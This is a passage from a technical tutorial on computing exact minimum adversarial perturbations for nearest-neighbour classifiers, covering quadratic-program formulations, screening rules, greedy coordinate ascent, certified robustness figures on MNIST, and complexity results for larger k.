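These programs have duals too, but δ = Aᵀλ no longer holds. For ℓ∞, the dual maximises hᵀλ over nonnegative λ for which the ℓ1 norm of Aᵀλ is at most 1. In the example, multipliers of 0.243 and 0.174 give 0.908, which equals the primal optimum. For ℓ1, the ℓ∞ norm of Aᵀλ must be at most 1 instead.

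### Why the classifier's metric must be Euclidean

The squared terms cancel because squared Euclidean distance is a sum of squares. They also cancel for Mahalanobis distances, so the same programs work with adjusted coefficients.

ℓ1 distance uses absolute values instead of squares, and the absolute values do not cancel. The inputs equally far from a1 and b2 form a bent line, which is horizontal at height 0.7 to the left of x = 0, rises diagonally to height 1.7 at x = 1, and is horizontal from there on. The region above the line, closer to b2, is not convex. For example, (0, 0.7) and (2, 1.7) are both on the line, but their midpoint (1, 1.2) is 1.2 from a1 and 2.2 from b2.

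Voráček and Hein determined the complexity of computing the exact minimum perturbation for nine combinations of metric and norm, with inputs restricted to the range from 0 to 1. Their results apply to nearest prototype classifiers, which include 1-NN.

| Classifier's metric | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
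| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For a classifier that uses ℓ1, as noted earlier, two training points are enough to make the problem hard. When the attacker uses ℓ1 too, Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a label change exists within a given distance. (NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check.)

Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether some set of items is valuable enough and still light enough to fit in a bag. Each coordinate represents an item. Moving a coordinate away from zero has no effect on which training point is closer until the last stretch of the move, which brings a gain proportional to the item's value. The full move uses an amount of the attacker's fixed budget equal to the item's weight. Since most partial moves are wasted, the attacker has to decide which coordinates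 to move all the way. With a Euclidean classifier, the gain is proportional to how far a coordinate moves, so this difficulty does not arise.

An ℓ∞ attacker avoids the difficulty in a different way. A budget of r allows a change of up to r in every coordinate, so changing one coordinate leaves no less budget for the others. The best move brings each coordinate as close to that of xⱼ as the budget allows. A step towards xⱼ reduces the ℓ1 distance to xⱼ by its full length, and it cannot reduce the distance to any other point by more. The same move is therefore best against all same-class points together, and a search over r finds the minimum for each xⱼ. If the classifier in the example used ℓ1, its label would change at r = 0.7, as the input moves towards b2.

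For classifiers that use ℓ∞, Voráček and Hein find that the distance to the boundary between two points is easy to compute for all three attackers, but that satisfying many such constraints at once is hard. Pairs of points therefore still give lower bounds, which can be close to the exact value. On MNIST, one of their learned ℓ∞ classifiers had a certified accuracy of 78.68 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks developed for neural networks, reduced its accuracy only to 78.86 per cent.

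### Limits on valid inputs

If each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the program has 2d more linear constraints, 0 ≤ z + δ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. It is still a quadratic or linear program, and it is still feasible because xⱼ is itself a valid image.

Limits on the perturbation can raise the minimum when they exclude the unrestricted solution. If the attacker in the example may not decrease the first coordinate, the solution at (−0.2, 0.908) is unavailable, and the ℓ2 minimum rises from 0.930 to 0.992, at (0, 0.992).

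Wang and colleagues do not include such limits, so their altered images may have pixels darker than black or brighter than white, and the true minimum over valid images can be larger than the one they report. Voráček and Hein also add the limits to their lower bounds. For their learned Euclidean classifier on MNIST, this raised the average ℓ2 bound from 1.86 to 1.96, close to the exact average of 1.99.

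If pixels must take whole-number values, the allowed inputs no longer form a convex set. The extreme case is an image with only black and white pixels, like the 4 that became a 9 after 13 flips. For such images, the number of differing pixels equals the squared Euclidean distance, so the constraints are still linear. But Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, because a pixel cannot flip partway. They used general-purpose solvers for integer programs and logical formulas, and report explaining 1-NN decisions in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points.

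### Ties at the solution

The program's solution always lies on the boundary when z starts with a strict A label. In the example, (−0.2, 0.908) is 1.505 from each of a1, a2 and b2, so if ties go to A, the label there is still A.

Barceló and colleagues treat this case exactly. They solve the program with non-strict inequalities and conclude that a label change exists within distance ℓ only if the optimum is strictly less than ℓ. To get the altered input, they find a direction that leads away from every bisector the solution lies on and take a small step in that direction.

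For 1-NN, the direction towards xⱼ is always such a direction. All the constraints hold strictly at xⱼ, so they hold strictly on the whole segment between the solution and xⱼ, except at the solution itself. In the example, moving one hundred-thousandth of the way to b2 breaks the tie and adds at most 0.000015 to the perturbation's length.

This fails if xⱼ has the same coordinates as a same-class point. The constraint for that pair becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every δ satisfies, although xⱼ can never be strictly closer than its duplicate. The attack should leave out such an xⱼ unless ties go to the other class.

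### The 2019 comparison with a neural network

Wang and colleagues used an exact method to measure the robust error of 1-NN, which is the share of test images that are misclassified or within a given distance of a label change. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 on MNIST, they found a robust error of 27.06 per cent for 1-NN and listed an error under attack of 81.68 per cent for a small convolutional neural network.

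The network figures match those Wong and Kolter published in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). That network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained without any protection against attacks. Wong and Kolter also trained the same architecture to resist perturbations of up to 0.1, by minimising an upper bound on the worst loss within that distance. Wang and colleagues left this second network out of their table. The full results include Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images in the same format.

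| Data | Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| MNIST | Network, ordinary training | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | Network, robust training | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network, ordinary training | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network, robust training | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |

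The networks were attacked with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the input within the allowed distance. This attack may miss successful perturbations, so the true error lies between the last two columns. Wong and Kolter's upper bound also comes from the dual of a linear program, but that program uses only an outer approximation of the network, and the bound gives no guarantee for networks trained in the ordinary way. For 1-NN the two columns are equal because the attack is exact.

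1-NN was therefore much more robust than an undefended network on MNIST and slightly more robust on Fashion-MNIST, but much less robust than a defended network. Wang and colleagues do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they expect its ordinary error to be high on more complex images.

The MNIST figure for 1-NN also depends on the setup. In 2022, Voráček and Hein certified an error of at most 21.7 per cent for 1-NN at the same distance. Their limits on pixel values would lower the error, but their classifier also had a slightly different error without attack, 3.1 per cent, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. Their learned prototypes reduced the exact robust error to 14.2 per cent.

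## Solving thousands of programs quickly

The exact attack is too slow for real images when it uses a general-purpose solver. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver takes 20 seconds for a single program with n = 6,000. At that rate, the 54,000 or so programs for one MNIST image would take 12.5 days. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner still considered solving many programs with so many constraints too computationally demanding for real-world datasets. Wang and colleagues' own algorithm finds the exact minimum in seconds per image by skipping nearly all the programs and solving the rest with a method suited to them.

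### Discarding whole programs

The attacker wants the shortest perturbation over all programs, so a program matters only if it can improve on ε̄, the best distance found so far. The solution for xⱼ is at least as long as each bisector distance Cᵢⱼ, so if even one same-class point has Cᵢⱼ ≥ ε̄, the attacker can discard the program for xⱼ without solving it.

In the four-point example, the program for b2 gives 0.930. The bisector of a1 and b1 is 1.600 away, which is farther, so the attacker can discard b1. The bisector of a2 and b1 is 0.400 away, so checking it alone would not have ruled out b1. Checking more same-class points therefore discards more programs but takes longer. Wang and colleagues found that very few checks suffice and used eight same-class points for each xⱼ.

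The rule works best when ε̄ becomes small early. Wang and colleagues therefore sort the other-class points by their distance from z, since nearby points usually give shorter perturbations. They tested this on 100 correctly classified MNIST images with the full training set:

| | Programs solved per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Without sorting | 25.49 | 36.7 |
| With sorting | 2.53 | 8.3 |

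Screening alone removes all but about 25 of the 54,000 programs, and sorting removes nine-tenths of the rest. The time falls less sharply because the attacker must still compute distances and bounds for every point in another class. If all programs take about equally long, these figures imply 1.2 seconds per program and a fixed overhead of about 5 seconds. With sorting, most of the time therefore goes into deciding which programs to solve.

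Sorting by distance doesn't help in the example. It puts b1 first, at a distance of 2.2, and solving b1's program gives 1.600. The bound for b2 is only 0.915, so the attacker has to solve b2's program too. Voráček and Hein instead start with the point that has the smallest bisector bound, using only the nearest same-class point to compute the bounds. This puts b2 first, and the attacker can then skip b1's program. An attacker who takes all the points in order of increasing bound can stop at the first bound that reaches ε̄.

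Before solving the first program, Voráček and Hein also check whether the bisector bound equals ε*. If it does, they need no program. This check was enough for 32.6 per cent of the correctly classified images for their learned MNIST classifier, and 73.0 per cent for a prototype classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The remaining images needed an average of 1.77 out of 3,600 possible quadratic programs on MNIST and 1.35 out of 1,152 on CIFAR-10. The same screening works for the linear programs of the other norms. The remaining MNIST images needed an average of 1.86 programs for ℓ1 and 2.75 for ℓ∞.

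Any successful attack can supply the first value of ε̄. Sitawarin and colleagues get theirs by running a fast gradient attack before their own search, and note that a closer starting value saves more work. In the example, the straight-line attack gives 0.992, which rules out b1 before the attacker solves any programs.

### Removing constraints from a program

Each remaining program still has thousands of constraints, most of which have no effect on the solution. Wang and colleagues prove a lemma that identifies some of them in advance. Let rⱼ be the length of the solution δ* for xⱼ. If

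$$\tfrac12\,(D_i^2-D_j^2)\ >\ \|x_j-x_i\|\,r_j ,$$

then the multiplier λᵢ is zero at the optimum, and the attacker can delete the constraint for xᵢ.

The condition means that z is already on xⱼ's side of the bisector between xᵢ and xⱼ and more than rⱼ away from it, so a perturbation of length rⱼ cannot reach the bisector.

To prove the lemma, write aᵢ for xⱼ − xᵢ. The product aᵢᵀδ* is at least −‖aᵢ‖rⱼ, which by assumption is greater than ½(Dⱼ² − Dᵢ²). The constraint for xᵢ therefore holds strictly at δ*, and a constraint that holds strictly has a zero multiplier. Deleting zero multipliers changes neither δ* = Aᵀλ nor the dual value. The primal and dual values of the shorter program still agree, so δ* is still optimal. ∎

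The attacker doesn't know rⱼ before solving the program, but can use any upper bound on it instead. Wang and colleagues suggest Dⱼ, because moving z to xⱼ satisfies every constraint. But this bound is weak, because it is guaranteed to remove a same-class point only if that point is more than three times as far from z as xⱼ is.

The best distance so far, ε̄, is usually much smaller, and the attacker can safely use it as the radius even when rⱼ is larger. Every constraint that the attacker removes with this radius holds for all perturbations of length up to ε̄, so any solution of the shortened program within that length also satisfies the full program. If there is no such solution, the full program cannot improve on ε̄.

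In the example, a1 and a2 are both closer to z than the B points are, so we can't remove either constraint. Suppose we add another class A point at (0, −6). Its bisector with b2 is the horizontal line at height −1.8. We must keep this constraint if we use a radius of 2.4, the distance to b2, but we can remove it if we use the radius of 1.600 from b1's program.

### Changing one multiplier at a time

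Wang and colleagues solve the dual of each remaining program by greedy coordinate ascent, which changes one multiplier per step. All multipliers start at zero. The gradient of the dual objective is

$$g=h-AA^{\top}\lambda=h-A\delta ,\qquad \delta=A^{\top}\lambda .$$

Its entry gᵢ is the amount by which the current δ falls short of constraint i. A negative entry means that δ goes further than that constraint requires. The method picks the multiplier with the largest possible change,

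$$i^*=\arg\max_i\ \bigl|\max(\lambda_i+g_i,\,0)-\lambda_i\bigr| ,$$

and then updates only that one:

$$\lambda_{i^*}\ \leftarrow\ \max\!\left(\lambda_{i^*}+\frac{g_{i^*}}{\|a_{i^*}\|^2},\ 0\right).$$

This is the best step for a single multiplier. Adding t to λᵢ changes the dual objective by tgᵢ − ½t²‖aᵢ‖², which is largest at t = gᵢ/‖aᵢ‖². The same step moves δ by taᵢ, which puts it on the bisector of xᵢ and xⱼ unless λᵢ would have to become negative.

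Here are the first six steps for b2. The lower bound in each row is √(2D), the distance that the current multipliers certify for this program.

| Step | Multiplier changed | δ | Length of δ | Lower bound | Both constraints hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | (−0.352, 0.845) | 0.915 | 0.915 | no |
| 2 | a2 | (−0.286, 0.958) | 1.000 | 0.925 | yes |
| 3 | a1 | (−0.255, 0.885) | 0.921 | 0.928 | no |
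| 4 | a2 | (−0.231, 0.927) | 0.955 | 0.929 | yes |
| 5 | a1 | (−0.220, 0.900) | 0.926 | 0.930 | no |
| 6 | a2 | (−0.211, 0.915) | 0.939 | 0.930 | yes |

The first two steps are the two projections from the previous section, which ended at a distance of 1.000. Coordinate ascent then continues, because it can also reduce a multiplier. At step 3, δ goes further than the constraint from a1 requires, so the method lowers that constraint's multiplier and δ moves back towards the bisector.

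After the solver's first step, the lower bound is a bisector distance, so the rule for discarding programs amounts to running one step of the solver. Voráček and Hein apply the same test throughout, and stop solving a program as soon as its dual value shows that it can't improve on ε̄.

### Why sparse solutions favour this method

Few bisectors pass through the solution, so few multipliers are positive there. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST programs, an average of about 50 multipliers were positive, less than 1 per cent of the average of 7,612.59 per program. They do not explain why this second average is larger than any single class in the MNIST training set. A general-purpose solver works on all the multipliers at every iteration. Greedy coordinate ascent starts with every multiplier at zero, which is the correct value for over 99 per cent of them, and can leave most of them unchanged.

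The greedy rule could still waste steps on multipliers that end at zero, but this seems rare. Fang, Fan and colleagues (2020) report in *Greed Meets Sparsity* that greedy methods that start from zero usually pick variables that are nonzero at the solution. Their study covers problems with non-negative variables, like the dual here. *Efficient Greedy Coordinate Descent for Composite Problems* (2018) gives an extreme case, a regression problem with only five nonzero variables in its solution. The greedy rule solved it in fewer than ten steps, while random selection had difficulty finding useful variables.

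Theory also gives some support to the greedy choice. Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, show that for a function of n variables, the greedy rule's guaranteed progress per step is never worse than random selection's and can be up to n times better. The theorem assumes that the function curves in every direction. The dual for MNIST does not, because it has about 6,000 multipliers but only 784 pixels, so many combined changes to the multipliers leave δ unchanged. The theorem therefore makes the greedy rule's advantage plausible but does not guarantee any particular speed for this attack.

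Each greedy step needs the whole gradient, so after changing one multiplier, the attacker has to update every gᵢ. Recomputing 6,000 inner products of 784-entry vectors would take about 4.7 million multiplications. But the inner products between training points don't depend on z, so the attacker can compute them once and reuse them for every input. An update then takes only a few operations per constraint.

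Wang and colleagues compared their greedy coordinate ascent solver with three general-purpose solvers (SCS, CVXOPT and ECOS), using the same sorting and screening for all four. Theirs was more than 60 times faster. They used only a tenth of the MNIST training images because the general-purpose solvers handled high-dimensional problems poorly, so the experiment doesn't show how large the advantage is on the full set.

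### Errors and how to detect them

A loose solver tolerance, like the rounded multipliers in the previous section, can leave δ short of a bisector. In the example, stopping after step 3 gives a distance of 0.921, less than the true minimum of 0.930. The attack has failed because the label is still A, but its distance looks better than the exact attack's. Averaging distances over many images can easily hide such failures.

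Besides checking the label of the final input, the attacker can compare the length of δ with the dual value, which is a lower bound on the length of any δ that satisfies the constraints of the same program. At step 3, δ has length 0.921 and the lower bound is 0.928, so δ cannot satisfy the constraints.

The attacker must run these checks before updating ε̄. If a failed attack sets ε̄ below the true minimum, the screening rule can discard the program that contains the minimum, and solving the later programs more accurately won't recover it.

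A δ that falls short can be repaired by moving it towards xⱼ − z, the perturbation that takes the input all the way to xⱼ. There, constraint i holds with ½‖aᵢ‖² to spare, so the necessary fraction of the way is

$$t=\max_{i:\,g_i>0}\ \frac{g_i}{g_i+\tfrac12\|a_i\|^2}.$$

After step 5, δ falls short of the constraint from a2 by 0.048. This gives t = 0.012, and the repaired perturbation has length 0.944. The length of the solution for b2 is therefore between 0.930 and 0.944. More steps narrow this interval, and the solver can stop once the interval is small enough. *Accelerating Non-Negative and Bounded-Variable Linear Regression Algorithms with Safe Screening* (2022) uses a similar stopping rule for a related problem, with a gap of 10⁻⁶ between the primal and dual values.

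The attacker can also stop before dealing with every program, but the result is then only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. On 100 MNIST images, Wang and colleagues got a mean perturbation of 1.530 using only the first program in the sorted list. The first ten programs gave 1.491, the same as the exact mean to three decimal places. The error on a single input can be much larger. In the example, stopping after b1 gives 1.600, 72 per cent above the minimum.

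The attacker can claim an exact result only if every other-class point has either a solved program or a lower bound of at least ε̄. If some points have neither, the minimum of ε̄ and their lower bounds is still a certified lower bound on the smallest perturbation. If the attacker stopped after solving only the program for b1, this certified bound would be 0.915, the bisector bound for b2, and the output would be the interval from 0.915 to 1.600.

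Mistakes in the screening code are harder to notice, because if it wrongly discards the program that contains the smallest perturbation, the algorithm still returns a valid but longer one. A test on a few hundred training points, where a general solver can solve every program without screening, can expose these mistakes. The solver's minimum should match the fast algorithm's to within the solver's tolerance.

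## Why the problem becomes combinatorial when k is greater than one

For k = 1, the attacker solves at most one program for each training point from another class. For larger k, the other neighbours can outvote the nearest point, so the label depends on which set of k points is nearest. The exact attack therefore needs a program for every set in which another class wins the vote.

Each of these sets has its own order-k Voronoi cell. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of k points, and each cell has up to k(n − k) constraints. The table shows how these numbers grow for 2,000 training points split evenly between two classes. The last column assumes a very fast solver that takes one millisecond per program.

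| k | Sets of k points | Sets with a class B majority | Constraints per set | Time for all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 1 second |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 670 million | 5,991 | 7.7 days |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9,975 | 4,200 years |

Each program stays manageable. The exponential growth in constraints with k that Wang and colleagues describe in their introduction occurs only in the total across all the programs. The region-based attack of Yang and colleagues is exact for every k if it searches all the cells, but they found this too slow for k greater than 1, so they used an approximate version to attack 3-NN.

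### Many cells are empty

Each set of k training points defines a cell, which is empty if no input has exactly those k points as its nearest neighbours. For training points on a line, the k nearest are always next to each other, so only n − k + 1 cells are nonempty. With 2,000 points and k = 3, that is 1,998 of the 1.3 billion cells.

In high dimensions, every set of k training points may have a nonempty cell. The squared distance from an input x to xᵢ is ‖x‖² − 2xᵢᵀx + ‖xᵢ‖², and the first term is the same for every training point, so only the other two affect the order of the distances. If the training points are affinely independent (no point lies in the flat space spanned by the others), we can choose x to produce any order, so no cell is empty. Affine independence requires at least n − 1 dimensions. Most datasets are somewhere between these two extremes. Yang and colleagues report that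 most regions were empty for random forests trained on real data, but they report no such finding for k-NN.

The attacker doesn't know in advance which cells are empty. Checking whether a cell's linear inequalities have a solution requires solving a linear program, so testing every cell would still mean solving hundreds of millions of linear programs for k = 3. GeoAdEx, described in a later section, avoids empty cells by moving between neighbouring cells across their shared facets.

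### The four-point example with k = 3

The example has four sets of three points. Two of them, {a2, b1, b2} and {a1, b1, b2}, have a class B majority.

The cell of {a2, b1, b2} is empty, because a1 can never be the farthest of the four points.

For {a1, b1, b2}, the point left out is a2, and the constraints are

$$x\ge -0.2\ \ (a1),\qquad x\ge 0.4\ \ (b1),\qquad 1.4x+2.4y\ge 1.9\ \ (b2).$$

The closest point to z on the third line is (0.345, 0.591), which violates x ≥ 0.4. The solution is therefore the corner (0.4, 0.558), where the second and third constraints hold with equality. Its distance from z is 0.687, and since the other cell is empty, ε* = 0.687.

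The multipliers confirm it. A multiplier of 0.0206 for b1 and 0.2326 for b2 gives

$$0.0206\,(3.6,\,0)+0.2326\,(1.4,\,2.4)\approx(0.4,\ 0.558),$$

and the dual value also corresponds to a distance of 0.687. The quick bounds from earlier, 0.684 and 0.700, were both close.

At the solution, the input is 1.885 from a2, b1 and b2, and 0.820 from a1. Moving it very slightly towards b1 and b2 makes a2 the farthest of the four, so 3-NN returns B.

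This perturbation is smaller than the 0.930 that 1-NN requires, because the attacker no longer has to move closer to b2 than to a1.

A larger k can also make the classifier harder to attack. Suppose we add a class B point at (0, −1.2). The label at z is still A for both classifiers, but ε* falls to 0.141 for 1-NN and only to 0.400 for 3-NN. The new point can change the 1-NN label by itself, but changing the 3-NN label takes a second B vote.

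### Choosing only the majority

Once b1 and b2 are both among the three nearest points, it doesn't matter which point is the third. Wang and colleagues use this to reduce the number of programs. For 3-NN with two classes, they choose two other-class points and one same-class point, and require the two other-class points to be closer than every same-class point except the chosen one.

For any odd k, let m = (k + 1)/2 as before. The attacker chooses a set J of m other-class points and a set E of m − 1 same-class points that may stay near the input. The program is then

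$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_j-x_i)^{\top}\delta\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(D_j^2-D_i^2)$$

for every j in J and every same-class i outside E.

Barceló and colleagues prove that these programs cover all successful attacks when there are two classes. If δ satisfies the constraints, at most m − 1 same-class points are strictly closer to the altered input than the farthest point in J. The other class therefore reaches m votes no later than the original class does, and wins if ties go to it. Conversely, if the other class wins at some input, we can take J to be the m points of that class nearest to the input. At most m − 1 same-class points are strictly closer than the farthest point in J, and we can put them in E.

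With 1,000 points in each class, 3-NN now needs about 500 million programs instead of 670 million, and each has 1,998 constraints instead of 5,991. For 5-NN, the number of programs falls from 1.3 × 10¹⁴ to 8.3 × 10¹³. The number still grows roughly like nᵏ, because J and E together contain k points.

With more than two classes, a label can win with fewer than m votes. The reduced programs can miss such wins, so an exact result requires searching whole cells.

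### Which choices can the attacker skip?

In the example, J must be {b1, b2}, and E contains either a1 or a2. If the attacker first solves the program without excusing a1 or a2, both B points must be closer than both A points, and the solution is (1.6, 1.658), at a distance of 2.304. Only the constraints from a1 hold with equality at this solution, so excusing a2 does not change it. Excusing a1 reduces the distance to the minimum of 0.687.

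This works for any J, as Wang and colleagues point out for 3-NN. Removing a constraint can change the solution only if that constraint's multiplier is positive. If about 50 multipliers are positive, as in the 1-NN programs for MNIST, the attacker has to try about 50 same-class points for each J instead of 1,000. For larger k, the attacker can exclude one point from the constraints at a time, solve again, and branch over the points whose multipliers are positive in the new solution.

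The attacker can also exclude some other-class points from J. By the lower bound for odd k, a point xⱼ can contribute to a new majority only after the input has moved at least the m-th largest bisector distance in its row. If this distance is at least ε̄, the length of the best attack so far, no J containing xⱼ can improve on that attack. For 3-NN, if 100 of the 1,000 other-class points remain, the number of possible pairs falls from 499,500 to 4,950.

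These rules keep the attack exact, but how much computation they save depends on the data. Heuristics, which the next section covers, solve only a few promising programs, so they may not find the smallest perturbation.

### Polynomial time when k is fixed

The complexity results for k-NN come mostly from research on counterfactual explanations, where finding the closest counterfactual is the same optimisation problem as finding ε*. Barceló and colleagues study the yes-or-no question of whether any input within distance ℓ of z gets a different label. An attacker who can answer this for every ℓ can find ε* to any accuracy by bisection.

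They prove that, for every fixed odd k, the problem can be solved in polynomial time when inputs are real-valued, there are two classes, and both the classifier and the attacker use Euclidean distance. Their algorithm solves a convex quadratic program for each choice of J and E. They note that Magagnini and colleagues described a very similar method in 2025 without analysing its complexity.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take thousands of years here, because k is in the exponent. Doubling the training set multiplies the number of sets by about 8 for k = 3, 32 for k = 5 and 512 for k = 9. A much better kind of algorithm would take time f(k) · nᶜ, where f may grow very fast but c is the same for every k. If c were 2, doubling the training set would multiply the time by 4 whether k was 3 or 9.

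Barceló and colleagues show that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist, because the problem is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter. W[1] plays a role like that of NP for problems in which one quantity is expected to stay small. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete if k is part of the input and so can grow with the training set.

### How finding a clique becomes an attack

A clique is a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. Deciding whether a network contains a clique of q nodes is a standard hard problem, even if every node has the same number of links. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any such network into a k-NN attack.

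Each node becomes a class B point at distance α from z. Two of these points are α apart if their nodes are linked, and farther apart otherwise. There are also q class A points at z, which the full proof moves slightly apart so that no two training points coincide. The classifier uses k = 2q − 1 neighbours, so the attacker needs q votes for B. The altered input must therefore be at least as close to q of the B points as it is to z.

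If those q points come from a clique, they and z are all the same distance from one another. They form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for q = 2 and a regular tetrahedron for q = 3. The attacker can move to its centre, at a distance of

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{q}{2(q+1)}}.$$

If even one pair of nodes is not linked, the B points are more spread out and the attacker has to move farther. So we can tell from ε* whether the network contains a clique.

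For example, six nodes with two links each can form either two separate triangles or one ring of six. Here q = 3, so k = 5. In the proof's construction, linked points are √10 apart and unlinked points are √14 apart. With two triangles, ε* is 1.936. The ring contains no triangle, so its best group is three consecutive nodes, which gives an ε* of 2.016.

The same-class points are all at the same location, so it makes no difference which of them remain among the k nearest neighbours. The difficulty is therefore finding a group of other-class points that the input can move close to all at once.

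The proof requires more than N² dimensions for a network of N nodes. If the dimension d is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every k. The bisectors between all pairs of the n training points divide the space into at most about n²ᵈ regions, and within each region the order of the training points by distance stays the same. The attacker can therefore solve one program per region. This is impractical for images, since the exponent for MNIST would be 1,568.

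Barceló and colleagues prove that, for the ℓ1 distance, the problem is NP-complete for every fixed odd k, even if each class has only (k + 1)/2 training points. There are then only k + 1 possible sets of neighbours, so the difficulty lies in choosing which coordinates to change, as in the knapsack proof for 1-NN. To extend that proof to larger k, they add k − 1 training points near the input, half from each class. The added points' votes cancel, so the two original points decide the label.

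### Does approximation help?

The clique proof applies only to computing ε* exactly. The two values of ε* differ by 4 per cent in the example above, but the difference that the proof guarantees shrinks quickly as the network grows. It is about 0.006 per cent for a clique of 10 in a network of 100 nodes with 50 links each. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within, say, 1 per cent of ε*.

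Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove a much stronger result about approximation, but for a different problem. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for k-NN models can always get within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the optimum, for any polynomial p. Their objective is

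$$\bigl(h(x')-y\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\theta ,$$

where h(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, y is the desired output, θ is the cost of the changes and λ sets its weight. The inputs are binary, and the cost can be, for example, the number of flipped bits.

The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a logical formula holds. Each clause involves three variables, as in "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". The training set has eight points per clause, one for each way to set its three variables. Each point has ½ in all the other coordinates. The seven points whose settings satisfy the clause have the value 0, and the eighth has a huge value.

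For a formula with c clauses, the model averages the values of the c nearest points, which are the points that match the input's settings, one per clause. The output is 0 if the input satisfies the whole formula and huge otherwise. The values are so large that the penalty for missing the target of 0 is more than $2^{p(n)}$ times the penalty for flipping every bit. An approximation algorithm would therefore have to find an input that satisfies the formula whenever one exists.

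This differs from computing ε* in several ways. The model predicts a number instead of taking a vote, and the objective combines the size of the change with the error in the output. The inputs are binary, while the fixed-k result uses continuous inputs. Because k is one-eighth of the number of training points, the theorem doesn't cover a fixed k such as 3 or 5.

Artelt and colleagues note that with a small enough λ, their objective reduces to finding the smallest change that gives the desired output, which is closer to ε*. But the inputs are still binary, and they say their findings do not cover continuous features. Their overview table lists counterfactual explanations for k-NN as NP-complete, with a footnote giving the exception for Euclidean distance.

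These theorems do not settle whether a fast algorithm can always get close to ε* when inputs are continuous, distance is Euclidean and k grows with the training set.

### Integer programs and SAT solvers

Instead of listing every J and E, an attacker can let a solver choose them. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, cⱼ is 1 if xⱼ belongs to J, and eᵢ is 1 if xᵢ belongs to E. The program minimises ½‖δ‖² subject to

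$$(x_j-x_i)^{\top}\delta\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(D_j^2-D_i^2)-M\,(1-c_j+e_i),$$

$$\sum_j c_j=m,\qquad \sum_i e_i=m-1,\qquad c_j,e_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

If xⱼ is in J and xᵢ is not in E, the term with M disappears and the usual constraint applies. Otherwise, a large enough M makes the constraint irrelevant. With 1,000 points in each class, the problem has a million of these constraints and 2,000 binary variables, whatever the value of k.

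The number of possible choices is as large as before, but the solver can rule out many at once. It first relaxes the binary variables, letting them take any value between 0 and 1, to get a lower bound on the perturbation size. It then fixes the variables one by one and abandons a partial choice as soon as the lower bound for that choice reaches ε̄. If the solver runs out of time, it still has a lower bound and, usually, a successful attack. But a large M makes the relaxation weak, so the solver may have to fix many variables before it can rule anything out.

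Barceló and colleagues credit Contardo and colleagues (2024) with an earlier mixed-integer program for counterfactual explanations and use their optimised implementation for the ℓ1 distance. For binary inputs, they compare an integer quadratic program with a new encoding for a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

The SAT encoding has one variable for each pixel of the altered image and one for each other-class point that could become its nearest neighbour. Pixels on which an other-class point xⱼ and a same-class point xᵢ agree don't affect which point is closer to the altered image. The image is therefore closer to xⱼ exactly when it matches xⱼ on more than half of the pixels on which the two points differ. This constraint applies only if the solver has chosen xⱼ as the nearest neighbour. Another constraint limits the number of flipped pixels,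 and a binary search over this limit finds the minimum.

Each pair of points from different classes adds one such constraint, so 1,000 points split evenly between two classes give 250,000. The encoding also extends to larger k if the solver chooses J and E, as in the mixed-integer program.

Barceló and colleagues tested only k = 1. They used a 2020 laptop with 16 GB of memory, and their data were random binary points and versions of MNIST at different image sizes. The integer program scaled significantly better than the SAT encoding on the random data, but its solver used eight threads and the SAT solver used only one. The earlier figure of under two minutes for thousands of points comes from their introduction. When they discuss their results, they are more cautious about size and describe computing explanations as practical for hundreds of features and up to a thousand points.

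## Searching only some of the regions

When there are too many sets of neighbours to try, the attacker can solve programs for a few promising sets and keep the shortest perturbation found. Yang and colleagues choose regions that contain training points from other classes. Wang and colleagues choose a group of other-class points to win the vote and then work out which same-class points can stay close.

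### Splitting the input space into convex regions

Yang and colleagues designed their attack for any classifier that is what they call (s, m)-decomposable. A classifier is (s, m)-decomposable if the input space splits into s convex polyhedra (regions with flat sides, possibly unbounded), each with at most m linear constraints, and the classifier gives all inputs in the same polyhedron the same label. For 1-NN the polyhedra are the Voronoi cells, so s is n and m is n − 1. For larger k they are the order-k cells, so s is $\binom{n}{k}$ and m is k(n − k).

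If yᵢ is the label on polyhedron Pᵢ, the exact region-based attack computes

$$\min_{i:\,y_i\neq f(z)}\ \ \min_{x\in P_i}\ \|x-z\| .$$

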